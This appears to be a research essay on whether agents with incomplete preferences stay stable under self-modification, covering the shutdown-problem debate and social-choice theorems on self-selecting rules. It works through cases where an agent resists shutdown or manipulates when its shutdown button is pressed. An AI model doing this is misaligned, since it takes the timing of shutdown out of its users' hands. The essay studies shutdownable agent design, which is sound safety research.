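Wentworth objected that Petersen had defined the problem away. On Wentworth's reading, an agent with this rule still completes its preferences, but all at once: it picks one of the permitted plans as soon as we switch it on, then acts as if it had a complete ranking that fits the plan. For someone who wants to be able to shut an AI down, the agent's actual behavior matters more than the options it had before it started.

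Petersen answered that the plan an agent picks doesn't reveal a complete ranking. A complete ranking can match the planner's choice from one menu and fail to predict its choice from another. Suppose the planner chooses P from a menu of Q, Q+ and P. That doesn't mean it prefers P to Q+, because it might take Q+ if it faced the same menu again. It doesn't rank the two equally either. If the menu were Q+, P and a slightly better version of P with 33 hectares, an agent that ranked Q+ and P equally would always take the improved P, but the planner might still take Q+.

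I think Petersen is right that the planner's preferences still have gaps, but Wentworth is right that the gaps don't determine how it will behave. Suppose the planner has Q and knows it can swap Q for P and then P for Q+. Keeping Q is dominated because the planner could get Q+ instead. Every plan the rule permits therefore starts by swapping Q for P, even though the planner can't rank the two. If P were the outcome in which someone presses the planner's shutdown button, the planner would have to arrange for someone to press it.

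The two sides also mean different things by "no preference". For Wentworth, an agent has no preference between two outcomes if it won't give up either to get the other. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley says that an agent has no preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other when offered just those two. The planner that has to swap Q for P now has a preference in Wentworth's sense, at least while it expects the second offer, but still has none in Thornley's.

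Petersen agreed that having several permitted plans isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down. Wentworth later wrote that it was unclear whether the rule solved the problem, but he was "reasonably optimistic" that a solution exists.

### Agents that don't care when they shut down

This matters in practice because Thornley wants to build AI agents with permanent gaps in their preferences. Suppose we build an agent to make money. Among long runs, it prefers making $2 to making $1, $3 to $2, and so on. If its preferences are complete, it can rank a short run, in which it shuts down early, equal to at most one of these long runs. It prefers the short run to some of the others and prefers the rest to the short run, so it will often have a reason to hasten or delay shutdown.

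Thornley's solution, described in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, is to train agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. To be useful, the agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but it should have none between trajectories of different lengths. Developers train the agent by giving it less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and hiding its earlier choices from it, which teaches it to choose between lengths at random. Thornley and coauthors found that the method worked on simple agents.

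These gaps are wider than the flood planner's. The planner would prefer P to Q if P gained enough homes, but no improvement is large enough to make Thornley's agent prefer a trajectory of one length to a trajectory of another. If the agent can also compare all trajectories of the same length, the trajectories of each length form a class of the kind Petersen's limit requires.

An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would still be dangerous. Thornley replies that a competent agent never chooses between definite lengths. Whatever it does, it gives every length some chance, so it is really choosing between lotteries. Suppose a paperclip maker can use up one paperclip to make early shutdown less likely:

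| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Paperclips if it shuts down early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it shuts down late | 3 | 2 |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized average value would resist shutdown, even though allowing it is better whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley proves that an agent with the right gaps in its preferences will allow shutdown in such cases, provided that it also won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes it has no preference between. Such an agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one time of shutdown to another, a property Thornley calls Neutrality.

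Under further conditions in the 2025 paper, the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probability of each trajectory length. Thornley notes that its preferences are then complete "in deployment", because it can rank all the lotteries it will face. The gaps in its preferences between trajectories of different lengths must still persist, because they are why the agent ignores those probabilities.

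Thornley doesn't expect trammelling to make the agent resist shutdown. Trammelling can turn a preferential gap into a preference, but it can't reverse a preference the agent already has, and the agent already prefers allowing shutdown to resisting it. This argument relies on the assumption that resisting always leaves the agent worse off at some trajectory length and never leaves it better off at any length.

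Wentworth's contract suggests how that assumption could fail. Suppose an agent that makes money is equally likely to face an easy market or a hard one, and its users would press the button early half the time in each. If it runs on, it makes $10 in an easy market and $2 in a hard one. If it shuts down early, it makes $1 in either. Now suppose it can, at no cost, have the button pressed in every hard market and in no easy one. The chance of early shutdown is still one half, and early shutdown is still worth $1. But the average value of running on rises from $6 to $10, because the agent now runs on only in easy markets. It is better off when it runs on and no worse off when it shuts down early, so Neutrality requires it to manipulate the button. If the manipulation cost 10 cents in both cases, Neutrality would neither require nor forbid it.

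The users would have good reason to object, even though the button is pressed just as often. They wanted to decide when to press it, and the agent has made that decision for them.

### May, must and does

The dispute conflates three claims: that an agent may leave its preferences incomplete, that it must do so, and that its later behavior will still show that they are incomplete.

Thornley's policy and Petersen's theorems support the first claim. An agent that can compare whole plans and stick to one may keep the gaps in its preferences, because it can avoid dominated plans without filling them. Wentworth and Lorell's argument shows that an agent that vetoes changes one at a time may be unable to keep choosing that way if it expects the right offers and accepts Stochastic Dominance. These results are compatible because they concern agents with the same preferences but different rules for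 acting on them.

None of the results establishes the second claim, and it is false if rewriting uses no resources. Suppose the planner can rewrite itself to value a hectare at exactly 1.5 homes. It will then pick a plan with the highest total at that rate, and such a plan is always undominated. The original planner therefore has no objection to the rewrite. It may keep the gaps in its preferences or fill them, so having gaps is not reflectively stable.

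This reverses if rewriting uses up even a little of the wetland budget. The planner can then do better by following the same plan without rewriting itself, so it must keep the gaps in its preferences. But this holds only if it can stick to a plan as reliably as the rewritten planner would. If it might abandon the plan halfway, the rewrite could be worth paying for.

On the third claim, Petersen's limit shows that if the outcomes divide into classes, some choices stay arbitrary even after unforeseen options appear. It doesn't show that the agent will refuse to give something up to cross a gap, and the agent sometimes has to cross one, as in the swap from Q to P. Neutrality is about what the agent will give up to get something, but it rules out resisting shutdown only where resistance leaves the agent no better off at any length. An observer couldn't tell whether the agent still has gaps by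 watching it carry out one plan, because some complete ranking would fit everything it did. The observer would need the earlier test of slightly improving one option in a pair.

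## Can stability mean that a choice rule selects itself?

Under non-rejection, we ask whether an agent prefers some other design to its own. Under the *self-selection* definition, we instead apply the agent's choice rule to a menu that contains the rule and its rivals, and call the rule stable if it selects itself.

The most developed version of this idea comes from voting theory. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) considers a society that must choose both a policy and the rule for choosing policies. If its voting rule would pick some other rule, the society has a reason, by its own standards, to switch. Koray proved that among rules that meet two mild-looking conditions, only dictatorships always pick themselves.

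### How to vote on voting rules

A voting rule takes every voter's ranking of the options and returns one winner. To apply it to a menu of rules, we need to know how the voters rank them. Koray assumes that voters judge rules only by their results, much as the flood planner judged each design by its expected outcome. Their rankings of the options therefore determine how they rank the rules. If one rule would pick x and another would pick y, a voter who prefers x to y also prefers the rule that picks x.

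Every voter is indifferent between two rules that would pick the same option, but Koray's voting rules need rankings without ties. Koray therefore requires only that a rule select itself under at least one way of breaking the voters' ties.

Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (2008), explain why we can't demand that a rule select itself however ties are broken. Suppose all the rivals pick the same option as the rule we are testing. Every voter is then indifferent among all the rules, so breaking the ties can produce any set of rankings. A rule would have to ignore the voters to pick itself under all of them. The same problem ruled out C_d(M) = {d} as a definition for agents that judge designs by their outcomes.

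A rule is *universally self-selective* if it passes this test on every finite menu of options, whatever the voters' rankings, and against every finite set of rivals. Koray's theorem uses three more terms:

- A rule is **neutral** if the names of the options make no difference. If we swap two names in every voter's ranking, the winner's name changes accordingly. This is what allows us to apply the same rule to policies and to rules.
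- A rule is **unanimous** if it picks any option that every voter ranks first.
- A rule is **dictatorial** if there is one voter whose top option it always picks.

### Plurality against Borda

Hermida-Rivera and Kerman (2025), in *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*, give an example with five voters and four options. Voters 1, 2 and 3 rank the options x, y, z, w. Voters 4 and 5 rank them y, z, w, x.

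The plurality rule picks the option with the most first places. The Borda rule gives an option 4 points for each first place, 3 for each second, 2 for each third and 1 for each last, and picks the option with the most points.

| Option | First places | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 3 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 14 |
| y | 2 | 3 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 17 |
| z | 0 | 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 |
| w | 0 | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 |

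Plurality picks x and Borda picks y. If the same people use the Borda rule to choose between these two rules, voters 1, 2 and 3 rank plurality first because they prefer x to y, and the other two rank Borda first. With two candidates, a first place is worth 2 points and a second place is worth 1. Plurality gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points and Borda gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, so the Borda rule picks plurality over itself.

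With different rankings, plurality rejects itself:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, w, z |
| 2 | x, y, z, w |
| 3 | y, w, z, x |
| 4 | z, y, w, x |
| 5 | w, y, z, x |

Plurality picks x, which has two first places while every other option has one. The Borda points are 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 11 for x, 3 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 16 for y, 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11 for z, and 2 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 12 for w, so Borda picks y. Voters 3, 4 and 5 prefer y to x, so if the society uses plurality to choose between the two rules, Borda wins by three votes to two.

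Borda fails because it violates property α, just as Erna's choices did. In the first case, it picks y when all four options are available, but if we remove z and w, it picks x by 8 points to 7. The vote between the two rules is a copy of the vote between x and y, so it has the same score.

Koray and Slinko describe 19 voters and four options for which Borda, plurality and two other well-known rules each pick a different option. If the voters rank these rules by the options they pick, the vote among the rules exactly copies the vote among the options, so each rule picks itself. A neutral rule can fail to pick itself only when the rules being compared leave some options unpicked or when several of them pick the same option.

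Two rules can also pick each other. *Universally Selection-Closed Families of Social Choice Functions* (Şenocak, 2009) gives an example with four voters. One rule is a version of Borda, and the other picks an option that no other option beats by majority vote. The two rules break ties differently. When they are the only rules on the menu, each picks the other, so a society that always followed its current rule would switch back and forth forever. If plurality is added to the menu, each of the two rules can pick itself.

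### From voters to criteria

Koray's theorem is about societies. We can apply it to a single self-modifying agent by treating the agent's criteria as the voters, though this step is not part of Koray's work. The flood planner then has two voters, one that ranks outcomes by homes protected and one by wetland preserved.

Earlier work has treated criteria this way. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011), the philosopher Samir Okasha showed that choosing a scientific theory by several criteria, such as simplicity and fit with the data, has the same formal structure as an election. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, traces the comparison to Kenneth May's 1954 work on how one person forms preferences and to a 1986 book by Arrow and Hervé Raynaud on decisions in industry.

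The step makes several assumptions about the agent:

- Each criterion ranks all the options, without ties.
- The agent's rule uses only these rankings, so it can't take into account how many more homes one option protects than another.
- The rule always returns exactly one option.
- Possible successors may combine the criteria differently, but they don't add new ones.

On this reading, an agent that balances its criteria may choose to stop balancing them. In an example from Koray and Slinko, two of three criteria rank five options in the order a, b, c, d, e, and the third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. The Borda rule gives each option from 5 points for first place down to 1 for last, so a gets 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 and b gets 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. An agent that uses this rule picks b, while an agent that follows only the first criterion picks a. Two of the three criteria rank a above b, so they favor the agent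 that picks a. When the Borda agent compares the two agents, with 2 points for first place and 1 for second, it prefers to be replaced by the single-criterion agent, by 5 points to 4.

### Koray's theorem

Koray proved that when there can be three or more options, a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial.

A dictatorial rule always selects itself. It picks the dictator's favorite option, so no rival rule can pick one the dictator likes better. The dictator therefore ranks the present rule first, or tied for first, so the rule picks itself.

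To prove the other half, suppose that a neutral rule F always selects itself, and that it picks x from some menu.

1. Take any losing option y. Some neutral rule G picks y from the same menu.
2. Each voter ranks F above G exactly when that voter ranks x above y. The choice between F and G is therefore a copy of the choice between x and y.
3. F picks itself over G. Since F is neutral, it also picks x when x and y are the only options. So whatever F picks from a menu also beats every other option on that menu head to head.
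4. Suppose we remove some losing options and F then picks z instead of x. Step 3 now implies both that x beats z, because F picked x from the full menu, and that z beats x, because F picked z from the smaller one. This is a contradiction, so F must still pick x, as property α requires.
5. Suppose x beats y and y beats z. From a menu of all three, F can't pick y, which loses to x, or z, which loses to y. It must pick x, so x beats z. F's head-to-head choices therefore form a complete and transitive ranking of the menu, and F picks the option at the top.

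The rest of the proof follows Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, in which Arrow showed that no method of combining several people's rankings into one can meet a short list of conditions without making someone a dictator.

6. When F chooses between two options, the result depends only on how the voters rank those two. Since F is neutral, the result depends on their rankings in the same way for every pair. Call a group of voters *decisive* if an option wins whenever everyone in the group prefers it and everyone else prefers the other option. Since F is unanimous, the group of all voters is decisive.
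7. Divide a decisive group into two parts, H and K. Suppose H ranks three options a, b, c, K ranks them b, c, a, and everyone else ranks them c, a, b. Both H and K prefer b to c, so b beats c. If b also beats a, then K is decisive by itself, because only K prefers b to a. Otherwise a beats b, and by step 5 a also beats c. Then H is decisive by itself, because only H prefers a to c.
8. We can keep dividing until the decisive group contains a single voter. A few more steps of the same kind show that this voter also gets their way when some of the others agree with them. F therefore always picks this voter's top option.

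Without unanimity, one other kind of rule is universally self-selective. Şenocak explains that a neutral rule has this property exactly when it is dictatorial or *anti-dictatorial*, meaning that it always picks the least favorite option of one particular voter. Like counterinduction, an anti-dictatorial rule selects itself by the same standard that makes it a bad rule, since no rival can pick anything that this voter likes less.

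Koray's definition requires a rule to select itself from menus with any finite number of rivals, but real societies usually consider one replacement at a time. In a 2011 referendum, for example, British voters chose between their existing system and a single alternative. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves that the result is the same in this case. A neutral rule that selects itself against each rival alone also selects itself from every larger menu, so dictatorships are still the only unanimous rules that qualify. The proof above shows why, since it compares F with only one rival at a time. An agent that considered possible successors one by one would therefore face the same result.

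### Why the definition collapses

An agent with several criteria uses a dictatorial rule if it follows one criterion and ignores the rest. That criterion ranks all the options, so the agent chooses as if it were maximizing an ordinal utility function, one whose numbers show only the order of its preferences. Only agents of this kind satisfy the definition, so it excludes the agents without a utility function that it was meant to cover.

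The collapse has already happened by step 5, because the agent then chooses from the top of a complete ranking. At that point the ranking could still combine the criteria in some complicated way, but steps 6 to 8 show that it must be the ranking of a single criterion, the dictator.

We can see both effects with the flood planner. Suppose it has three plans: a wall, which is best for homes and worst for wetland; a marsh, which is the reverse; and a mixed plan, which is second on both. The planner wants to compromise, so it chooses the plan whose worse rank is best, and breaks ties by choosing the plan that protects more homes. Under this rule, it picks the mixed plan.

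Now suppose the planner can become one that cares only about homes, which would pick the wall. This successor is better for homes and the present planner is better for wetland, so each ranks first on one criterion and second on the other. The present planner settles ties in favor of homes, so it stops compromising and becomes the homes-only planner. If it settled ties in favor of wetland, it would become a planner that cares only about wetland. A neutral planner with two criteria always has this problem. When its criteria rank two options differently, it must follow one criterion over the other, and it must follow the same one every time.

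### Does the agent have to pick one option, using only rankings?

The flood planner as first described doesn't settle every conflict, and it may take any undominated option. We could therefore require only that it *may* choose itself, written d ∈ C_d(M). It passes this weaker test because, whichever undominated option it takes, no other design can take one that is at least as good on both measures and better on one. But this test is the same as non-rejection, and self-selection was more demanding only because we required the rule to return a single option.

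The assumption that the rule uses only rankings is also unrealistic for many artificial agents, which can add up scores. Suppose a planner values each hectare at 1.5 homes and picks the option with the highest total. This planner always selects itself, because a rule's score is the total of the option it picks, and no other rule can pick an option with a higher total. Yet neither criterion is a dictator. Okasha discusses Amartya Sen's similar escape from Arrow's theorem.

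Scores let the agent balance its criteria, but they don't prevent the collapse, because Steps 1 to 5 work the same way if each criterion gives every option a score. Any neutral rule that returns a single option and always selects itself must therefore have a complete ranking of the possible combinations of scores. The planner that adds its scores, for example, ranks the combinations by their total. The conclusion that matters for agents without a utility function therefore doesn't depend on the assumption about rankings.

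### Is every neutral rule a possible successor?

Step 1 requires a rival rule that picks the losing option y, and such a rule might be absurd. Koray and Slinko object that a self-selective rule has to prevail even against the "most ridiculous rules", which no society would consider using. Şenocak makes a similar complaint about a related theorem.

The premise is more plausible for a program that can rewrite its own code. It could copy its present rule and add one exception, so that the copy picks y when the criteria rank the options this way. The copy behaves identically in every other case, so the two designs differ only in whether the agent gets x or y in this one. The objection that a successor must make many decisions, not just one, is therefore weak here.

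But the agent's menu may not include every successor it could write. The agent might consider only a few designs, or its developers might prevent it from adopting certain kinds. Limiting the rivals can let more rules pass, but some rules fail even against ordinary rivals. Having plurality on the menu was enough to make Borda reject itself, and having a planner that cared about homes was enough to make the compromising planner do the same.

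### Can every pattern of criteria occur?

Koray's theorem also assumes that the criteria could rank the options in any combination of ways. Morreau argues that this is often false for criteria, even if it is reasonable for voters. For example, new data can change which theory fits best but not which is simplest, because simplicity depends only on the theories themselves.

Morreau illustrates this with a model of seven theories and two criteria, simplicity and fit. If we allow ties, there are 47,293 ways to rank seven theories, and so more than 2.2 billion combinations of rankings by two criteria. But simplicity always gives the same ranking, and the model has only 511 possible sets of data, so at most 511 of these combinations can occur.

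Excluding some combinations doesn't necessarily help. The compromising planner failed in a case where ranking the plans by homes gave exactly the opposite order to ranking them by wetland. Even if its two criteria always gave opposite orders, a neutral planner that always selected itself would have to follow one of the criteria.

Nguyen (2019), in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference*, studies Arrow's theorem when one criterion's ranking never changes. The criteria can then be combined without a dictator, but for any three options, either the fixed criterion settles at least one of the pairs by itself, or some other criterion settles all three pairs.

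Suppose an AI agent has a fixed criterion that ranks safe options above unsafe ones, and a performance criterion whose ranking varies. It could use the fixed criterion to choose between a safe option and an unsafe one, and performance to choose between options that are both safe or both unsafe, so neither criterion is a dictator. If the agent judges successors the same way, by the options they pick, it will select itself. But it still has a complete ranking, with safe options at the top and performance deciding the order within each group.

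One restriction that avoids the collapse is that every menu has a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others by a majority. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman prove that, under this restriction, the rule of picking the Condorcet winner always selects itself, and that it is the only neutral and unanimous rule that does so and treats all voters alike.

This rule doesn't need a complete ranking. Suppose three criteria all rank x first, but they rank the other options a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. The rule picks x from the full menu. Between pairs of the others, it picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, so no ranking can produce its choices. The step that made F's choices transitive used a menu of all three options. That step doesn't apply here because the menu of a, b and c has no Condorcet winner, so the restriction excludes it. An agent that relied on this restriction would need some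 assurance that it would never face such a menu. The rule also doesn't help the flood planner, who has only two criteria, because it would pick an option only if homes and wetland both ranked that option first.

An agent that makes many different decisions is unlikely to avoid the troublesome patterns. Morreau proves a version of Arrow's theorem that requires only that, for each way the criteria could rank three options, they rank some three options that way at some point. No particular options have to appear in every order. If this requirement is met and the agent's method of combining criteria is neutral and respects unanimous rankings, one criterion must be a dictator. In Morreau's model, twelve theories and 52 possible sets of data are enough to meet the requirement.

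### Should the present design count like any other option?

Neutrality is harder to defend for an agent that already has a design. The strict rule, under which the planner changes only if the change is an improvement, isn't neutral because it favors the status quo. Gafni (2025) drops neutrality for this reason in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, noting that many real constitutions also favor the status quo, for instance by requiring a supermajority for change. Koray and Slinko say their results don't depend on neutrality either, as long as we define self-selection suitably for non-neutral rules.

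In Gafni's model, voters say yes or no to a series of proposals. Each voter prefers the rule more likely to give the result they want. A rule maintains itself if the voters, using that rule, would never replace it.

Even without neutrality, a dictatorship can be the only rule that maintains itself. Gafni reaches this result for rules that respect unanimous votes and never reject a proposal because it gained support. The result assumes that each voter is equally likely to favor or oppose any proposal, independently of the others, and that voters who are indifferent between two rules might vote for either.

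The result changes if indifferent voters support the status quo. Suppose the flood planner accepts a proposal only if it benefits both homes and wetland, so each criterion has a veto. When the two criteria agree about a proposal, this rule's decision matches both. When they disagree, any rule's decision matches exactly one. A replacement can therefore be more likely to match one criterion only if it is less likely to match the other. At least one criterion will always veto the replacement, so the planner keeps its rule even though it lacks a complete ranking.

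A rule that gives each of three criteria a veto is less stable. Suppose every proposal benefits exactly two of the criteria, with each pair equally likely. Under the veto rule, no proposal ever passes, so each criterion gets the outcome it favors only when it is the one opposed, which is a third of the time. Under majority rule, every proposal passes, and each criterion gets the outcome it favors two thirds of the time. All three criteria would therefore favor switching to majority rule, so the veto rule would select it. Gafni proves a general result for rules that give each voter a weight and pass a proposal if its supporters have enough combined weight. If indifferent voters support the status quo, such a rule maintains itself under every belief the voters might share about future proposals exactly when no minimal group able to pass a proposal has more than two members.

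## Do limits on the rivals, or a separate rule for amendments, rescue self-selection?

Koray's theorem shows that only dictatorships select themselves against every neutral rival, however the criteria rank the options. Researchers have tried to let more rules pass by barring some rivals, excluding some rankings, or giving the present rule an advantage. If an agent can rewrite itself, we also have to ask who or what would enforce these limits.

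### Barring inefficient rivals

A rule is efficient if it never picks a dominated option, meaning one that another option beats on every criterion. Koray and Slinko suppose that a society's constitution bars inefficient rules, and they think it would be hard to argue against the ban. Under this ban, with at least three criteria, the only efficient rules that always select themselves are dictatorships and *Pareto antidictatorships*. A Pareto antidictatorship discards the dominated options and picks whichever remaining option one particular criterion ranks lowest.

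Suppose the flood planner now has a third criterion, cost, and three plans:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Marsh | Wall | Pumps |
| Homes | Wall | Marsh | Pumps |
| Wetland | Marsh | Pumps | Wall |

The Pareto antidictatorship of cost discards the pumps because the marsh is better by every criterion. It then picks the wall over the marsh because the wall costs more. If the marsh becomes unavailable, neither remaining plan dominates the other, so the rule picks the pumps, which cost more than the wall. Removing an unchosen plan has changed the choice, which violates property α. No ranking can produce these choices, so this rule selects itself without collapsing.

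Koray and Slinko say in favor of the antidictatorship that its choice is always efficient, depends on every voter's opinion, and gives nobody an unfair advantage. But it is an odd design for an agent, since a designer would hardly want the cost criterion used to find the most expensive undominated plan. And with only two criteria, it no longer avoids dictatorship. The two criteria then rank the undominated options in opposite orders, so the antidictatorship of homes picks the best undominated option for wetland, exactly as a dictatorship of wetland would.

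The ban also has to be strict. Suppose we relax it slightly, so that a rival may pick an option that only one other option dominates. The list can now include a rival that picks the pumps. When the antidictatorship of cost chooses between itself and this rival, neither dominates the other, because the wall is better for cost and homes and the pumps are better for wetland. It therefore picks the rival, because the pumps cost more. Koray and Slinko prove that only dictatorships select themselves under this relaxed ban or looser bans of the same kind.

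### Who draws up the list of rivals?

If the agent may draw up its own list of candidate rules, the test is vacuous, because any rule selects itself from a list that contains nothing else. The list needs a justification other than the stability it produces.

An agent has a reason to exclude inefficient designs. Even without a ban, the planner would discard the design that picks the pumps if the menu also contained a design that picks the marsh. The ban matters when the agent compares too few designs at once. We might instead require the menu to contain one design for every option, but then every neutral rule would select itself, so the test would accept too many rules.

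Koray and Slinko mention another approach, by Houy, in which voters judge rules on their merits rather than by their results. For example, a voter might object to dictatorship even if it would benefit them. An agent's criteria could likewise count against designs that follow a single criterion. But the criteria could also favor whichever design the agent already has, and then every design would be stable.

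Developers could set the list of rivals themselves. The agent's stability would then depend partly on whether it could run a program that isn't on the list.

### Simpler rivals and families of rules

Some agents might be able to identify the best option by each criterion but not rank the rest. This could justify considering only rules that use just each criterion's first choice, as the plurality rule does. *Characterization of self-selective social choice functions on the tops-only domain* (Koray and Unel, 2003) shows that even with this restriction, dictatorships are the only neutral and unanimous rules that select themselves.

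Even a short list of rivals can exclude nearly all the rules being considered. Koray and Slinko consider rules that always pick some voter's first choice but may use the full rankings to decide whose. If the list contains just the dictatorships, one for each voter, the only rules that pass are the dictatorships themselves and rules that pick whichever of the first choices one particular voter ranks lowest. For an agent, a dictatorship is a design that drops all but one criterion. Such designs are among the simplest successors an agent could write, so leaving them off the list would be hard to justify.

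*Selection closedness and scoring correspondences* (2024) places a weaker requirement on each rule. A family of rules is selection-closed if each member, when used to choose among the available rules, can pick some member of the family, though not necessarily itself. This is close to the definition of a reflectively stable property, with membership in the family as the property. The family of all neutral rules is trivially selection-closed. A smaller family is selection-closed only if every member is a dictatorship or always picks one voter's least favorite option.

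The proof in Şenocak's thesis relies on peculiar rivals. One of them follows a single criterion, say homes, but picks the best option for homes when the number of options is odd and the worst when it is even. Suppose a family contains this rule, and there are three plans. The rule picks the best plan for homes. If it must then choose between itself and a rival that would pick a different plan, it has two options, an even number, so it picks the rule that is worse for homes, which is the rival. The family must therefore contain that rival too. Further steps of this kind show that it must contain every neutral rule.

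The 2024 paper weakens the test again by letting us add other members of the family to the menu. Families based on the Borda rule and many similar scoring rules now pass. The family of all efficient rules still fails, and so does the family of rules that pick a Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

The earlier Borda agent with three criteria shows why adding members helps. It preferred a single-criterion successor to itself by 5 points to 4. Suppose we add two more Borda agents that differ from the first only in how they break ties. The first two criteria rank the successor above all three Borda agents, and the third criterion ranks it last.

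| Design | Points from the first two criteria | Points from the third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-criterion successor | 4 + 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Present Borda agent | 3 + 3 | 4 | 10 |
| First copy | 2 + 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Second copy | 1 + 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Borda agent now selects itself, but only because the copies widen the gap between it and the successor in the third criterion's ranking. An agent that can write programs could easily fill its menu with such copies. The weaker test is also close to vacuous because, as Şenocak notes, removing any one rule from the family of all neutral rules leaves a family that passes it.

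### Menus with a majority winner

We could restrict the rankings instead of the rivals. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* showed that the Condorcet rule, which picks the majority winner, selects itself if every menu has such a winner. The rule avoided collapse only because this restriction excluded some smaller menus.

An agent might expect every menu to have a majority winner if the options lie along a line. Suppose the planner is choosing the height of a wall, and each criterion ranks one height best and the others lower the further they are above or below it. If the number of criteria is odd, the median of these best heights beats every other height by a majority. The same holds when we remove some of the heights, so every menu has a majority winner and there are no menus to exclude. The majority's choices between pairs then form a complete ranking, and the collapse returns.

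If we don't insist on neutrality, other rules also pass when the options lie along a line. Bhattacharya (2023), in *Constitutionally consistent social choice functions on trees*, studies rules whose choice doesn't change when we remove options they didn't pick, and considers this condition essentially the same as self-selection. Suppose three criteria favor walls of 1, 2 and 5 meters. A rule that picks the lowest favorite chooses 1 meter, one that picks the median chooses 2, and one that picks the highest chooses 5. All three rules meet the condition, but each also has a complete ranking of the heights.

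Koray's theorem assumes that a rule returns a single option, but the flood planner may permit several. According to Koray and Slinko, Koray allowed several winners in an unpublished 1998 paper and returned to the Condorcet rule, which he found to be the maximal neutral rule that selects itself.

Suppose the Condorcet rule permits every option that no other option beats by a majority. With two criteria, one option beats another only if it ranks higher on both, so the rule permits exactly the undominated options. This is the flood planner's original rule, and self-selection becomes non-rejection again. With three criteria, the majority comparisons can form a cycle in which every option loses to another. The rule then permits nothing, unless we add a provision for cycles.

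### How many votes should a change need?

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) gives the present rule an advantage over its rivals. The present rule stays in place unless enough voters want to replace it.

In their model, n voters will choose between the status quo and a change. A rule is a number s, and the change passes if at least s voters support it. Voter i will support the change with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. A voter gets a utility of 1 if the decision goes the way they want and 0 otherwise. Voters compare rules before they know which side they will be on. A rule s is *self-stable* if, for every other rule s′, fewer than s voters strictly prefer s′ to s.

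If we again treat an agent's criteria as voters, pᵢ is the chance that a proposed change will be good by criterion i. To find a criterion's favorite rule, we check, for each possible number of supporters, whether the criterion is more likely to be among the supporters or the opponents.

Suppose each of five criteria favors only 1% of changes. All five still favor simple majority, which is the only self-stable rule. If exactly three criteria support a change, each has a 3/5 chance of being one of the three, so each favors a rule that passes such changes. If exactly two support it, each is more likely to be an opponent, so each favors a rule that blocks them. A criterion's favorite rule depends on how often it favors change compared with the others, not on how often it favors change overall.

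When the criteria differ, there may be no self-stable rule. In Barbera and Jackson's example with five voters, the first three each support half of all changes, the fourth supports 3/8 and the fifth supports 3/16. The first three prefer s = 2, the fourth prefers s = 3 and the fifth prefers s = 4. Each voter likes a rule less the further it is from their favorite in either direction.

| Present rule | Votes needed to replace it | Who would replace it | New rule |
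|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | All five | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | The fourth and fifth | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | The first three | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | The first four | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | All five | 4 |

An agent with criteria like these could switch back and forth between 2 and 3 forever.

Barbera and Jackson show that such cases are in one sense a minority. If a set of probabilities has no self-stable rule, replacing each pᵢ with 1 − pᵢ gives a set that has one. A self-stable rule isn't always the best one, however. Suppose four of ten voters support 1% of changes and the other six support 99%. Simple majority, which needs six votes, gives the voters the highest total expected utility. But the six who favor change would use it to lower the threshold to four. Only the rules that need seven or eight votes are self-stable.

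If we ban thresholds below a simple majority, some rule is always self-stable. With the five voters above, that rule is s = 3, because only the fifth voter wants to change it to another permitted rule. The ban also has a justification that doesn't depend on stability. If two criteria out of five could make a change, the planner could adopt a plan that only two support, return to the old plan because the other three prefer it, and keep switching between them.

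But the ban may not last. In a 2002 draft, Barbera and Jackson point out that when a constitution is open to amendment, nothing may stop a large enough group from adopting a lower threshold. An agent that can rewrite its list of permitted rules has the same problem.

Their list also leaves out rules that give some voters more weight. Gafni showed that once we allow such rules as rivals, dictatorship can be the only rule that survives. To see how, suppose each of five criteria is equally likely to favor or oppose any proposal. Under majority rule, the outcome always matches a given criterion's verdict when the other four split evenly, and half the time when they don't.

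| Rule | Chance that a criterion with a vote gets its way |
|---|---|
| Majority of all five | 0.6875 |
| Majority of three | 0.75 |
| A change passes if either of two supports it | 0.75 |
| One criterion decides | 1 |

Under the first rule, three criteria have enough votes to exclude the other two, and all three gain by doing so. Two of those three then lose nothing by switching to the third rule, so they might vote for it. Under that rule one vote is enough to make a change, so either of the two can make itself the dictator. The switch to the third rule depends on indifferent criteria voting for change. If they always support the status quo, the process can stop at the majority of three or earlier.

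### A separate threshold for amendments

Barbera and Jackson's main remedy is a constitution with two thresholds, s for ordinary decisions and S for changing s. They call the constitution (s, S) self-stable if, for every other rule s′, fewer than S voters prefer s′ to s. With the same five voters, whose favorites were 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4, a higher S makes more ordinary rules stable:

| Votes needed for an amendment (S) | Ordinary rules that are stable |
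|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | None |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 2, 3 and 4 |

Every society in their model has a self-stable constitution. One such constitution uses simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for amendments. Another uses the median of the voters' favorite thresholds for ordinary decisions and any threshold S that is at least a majority for amendments.

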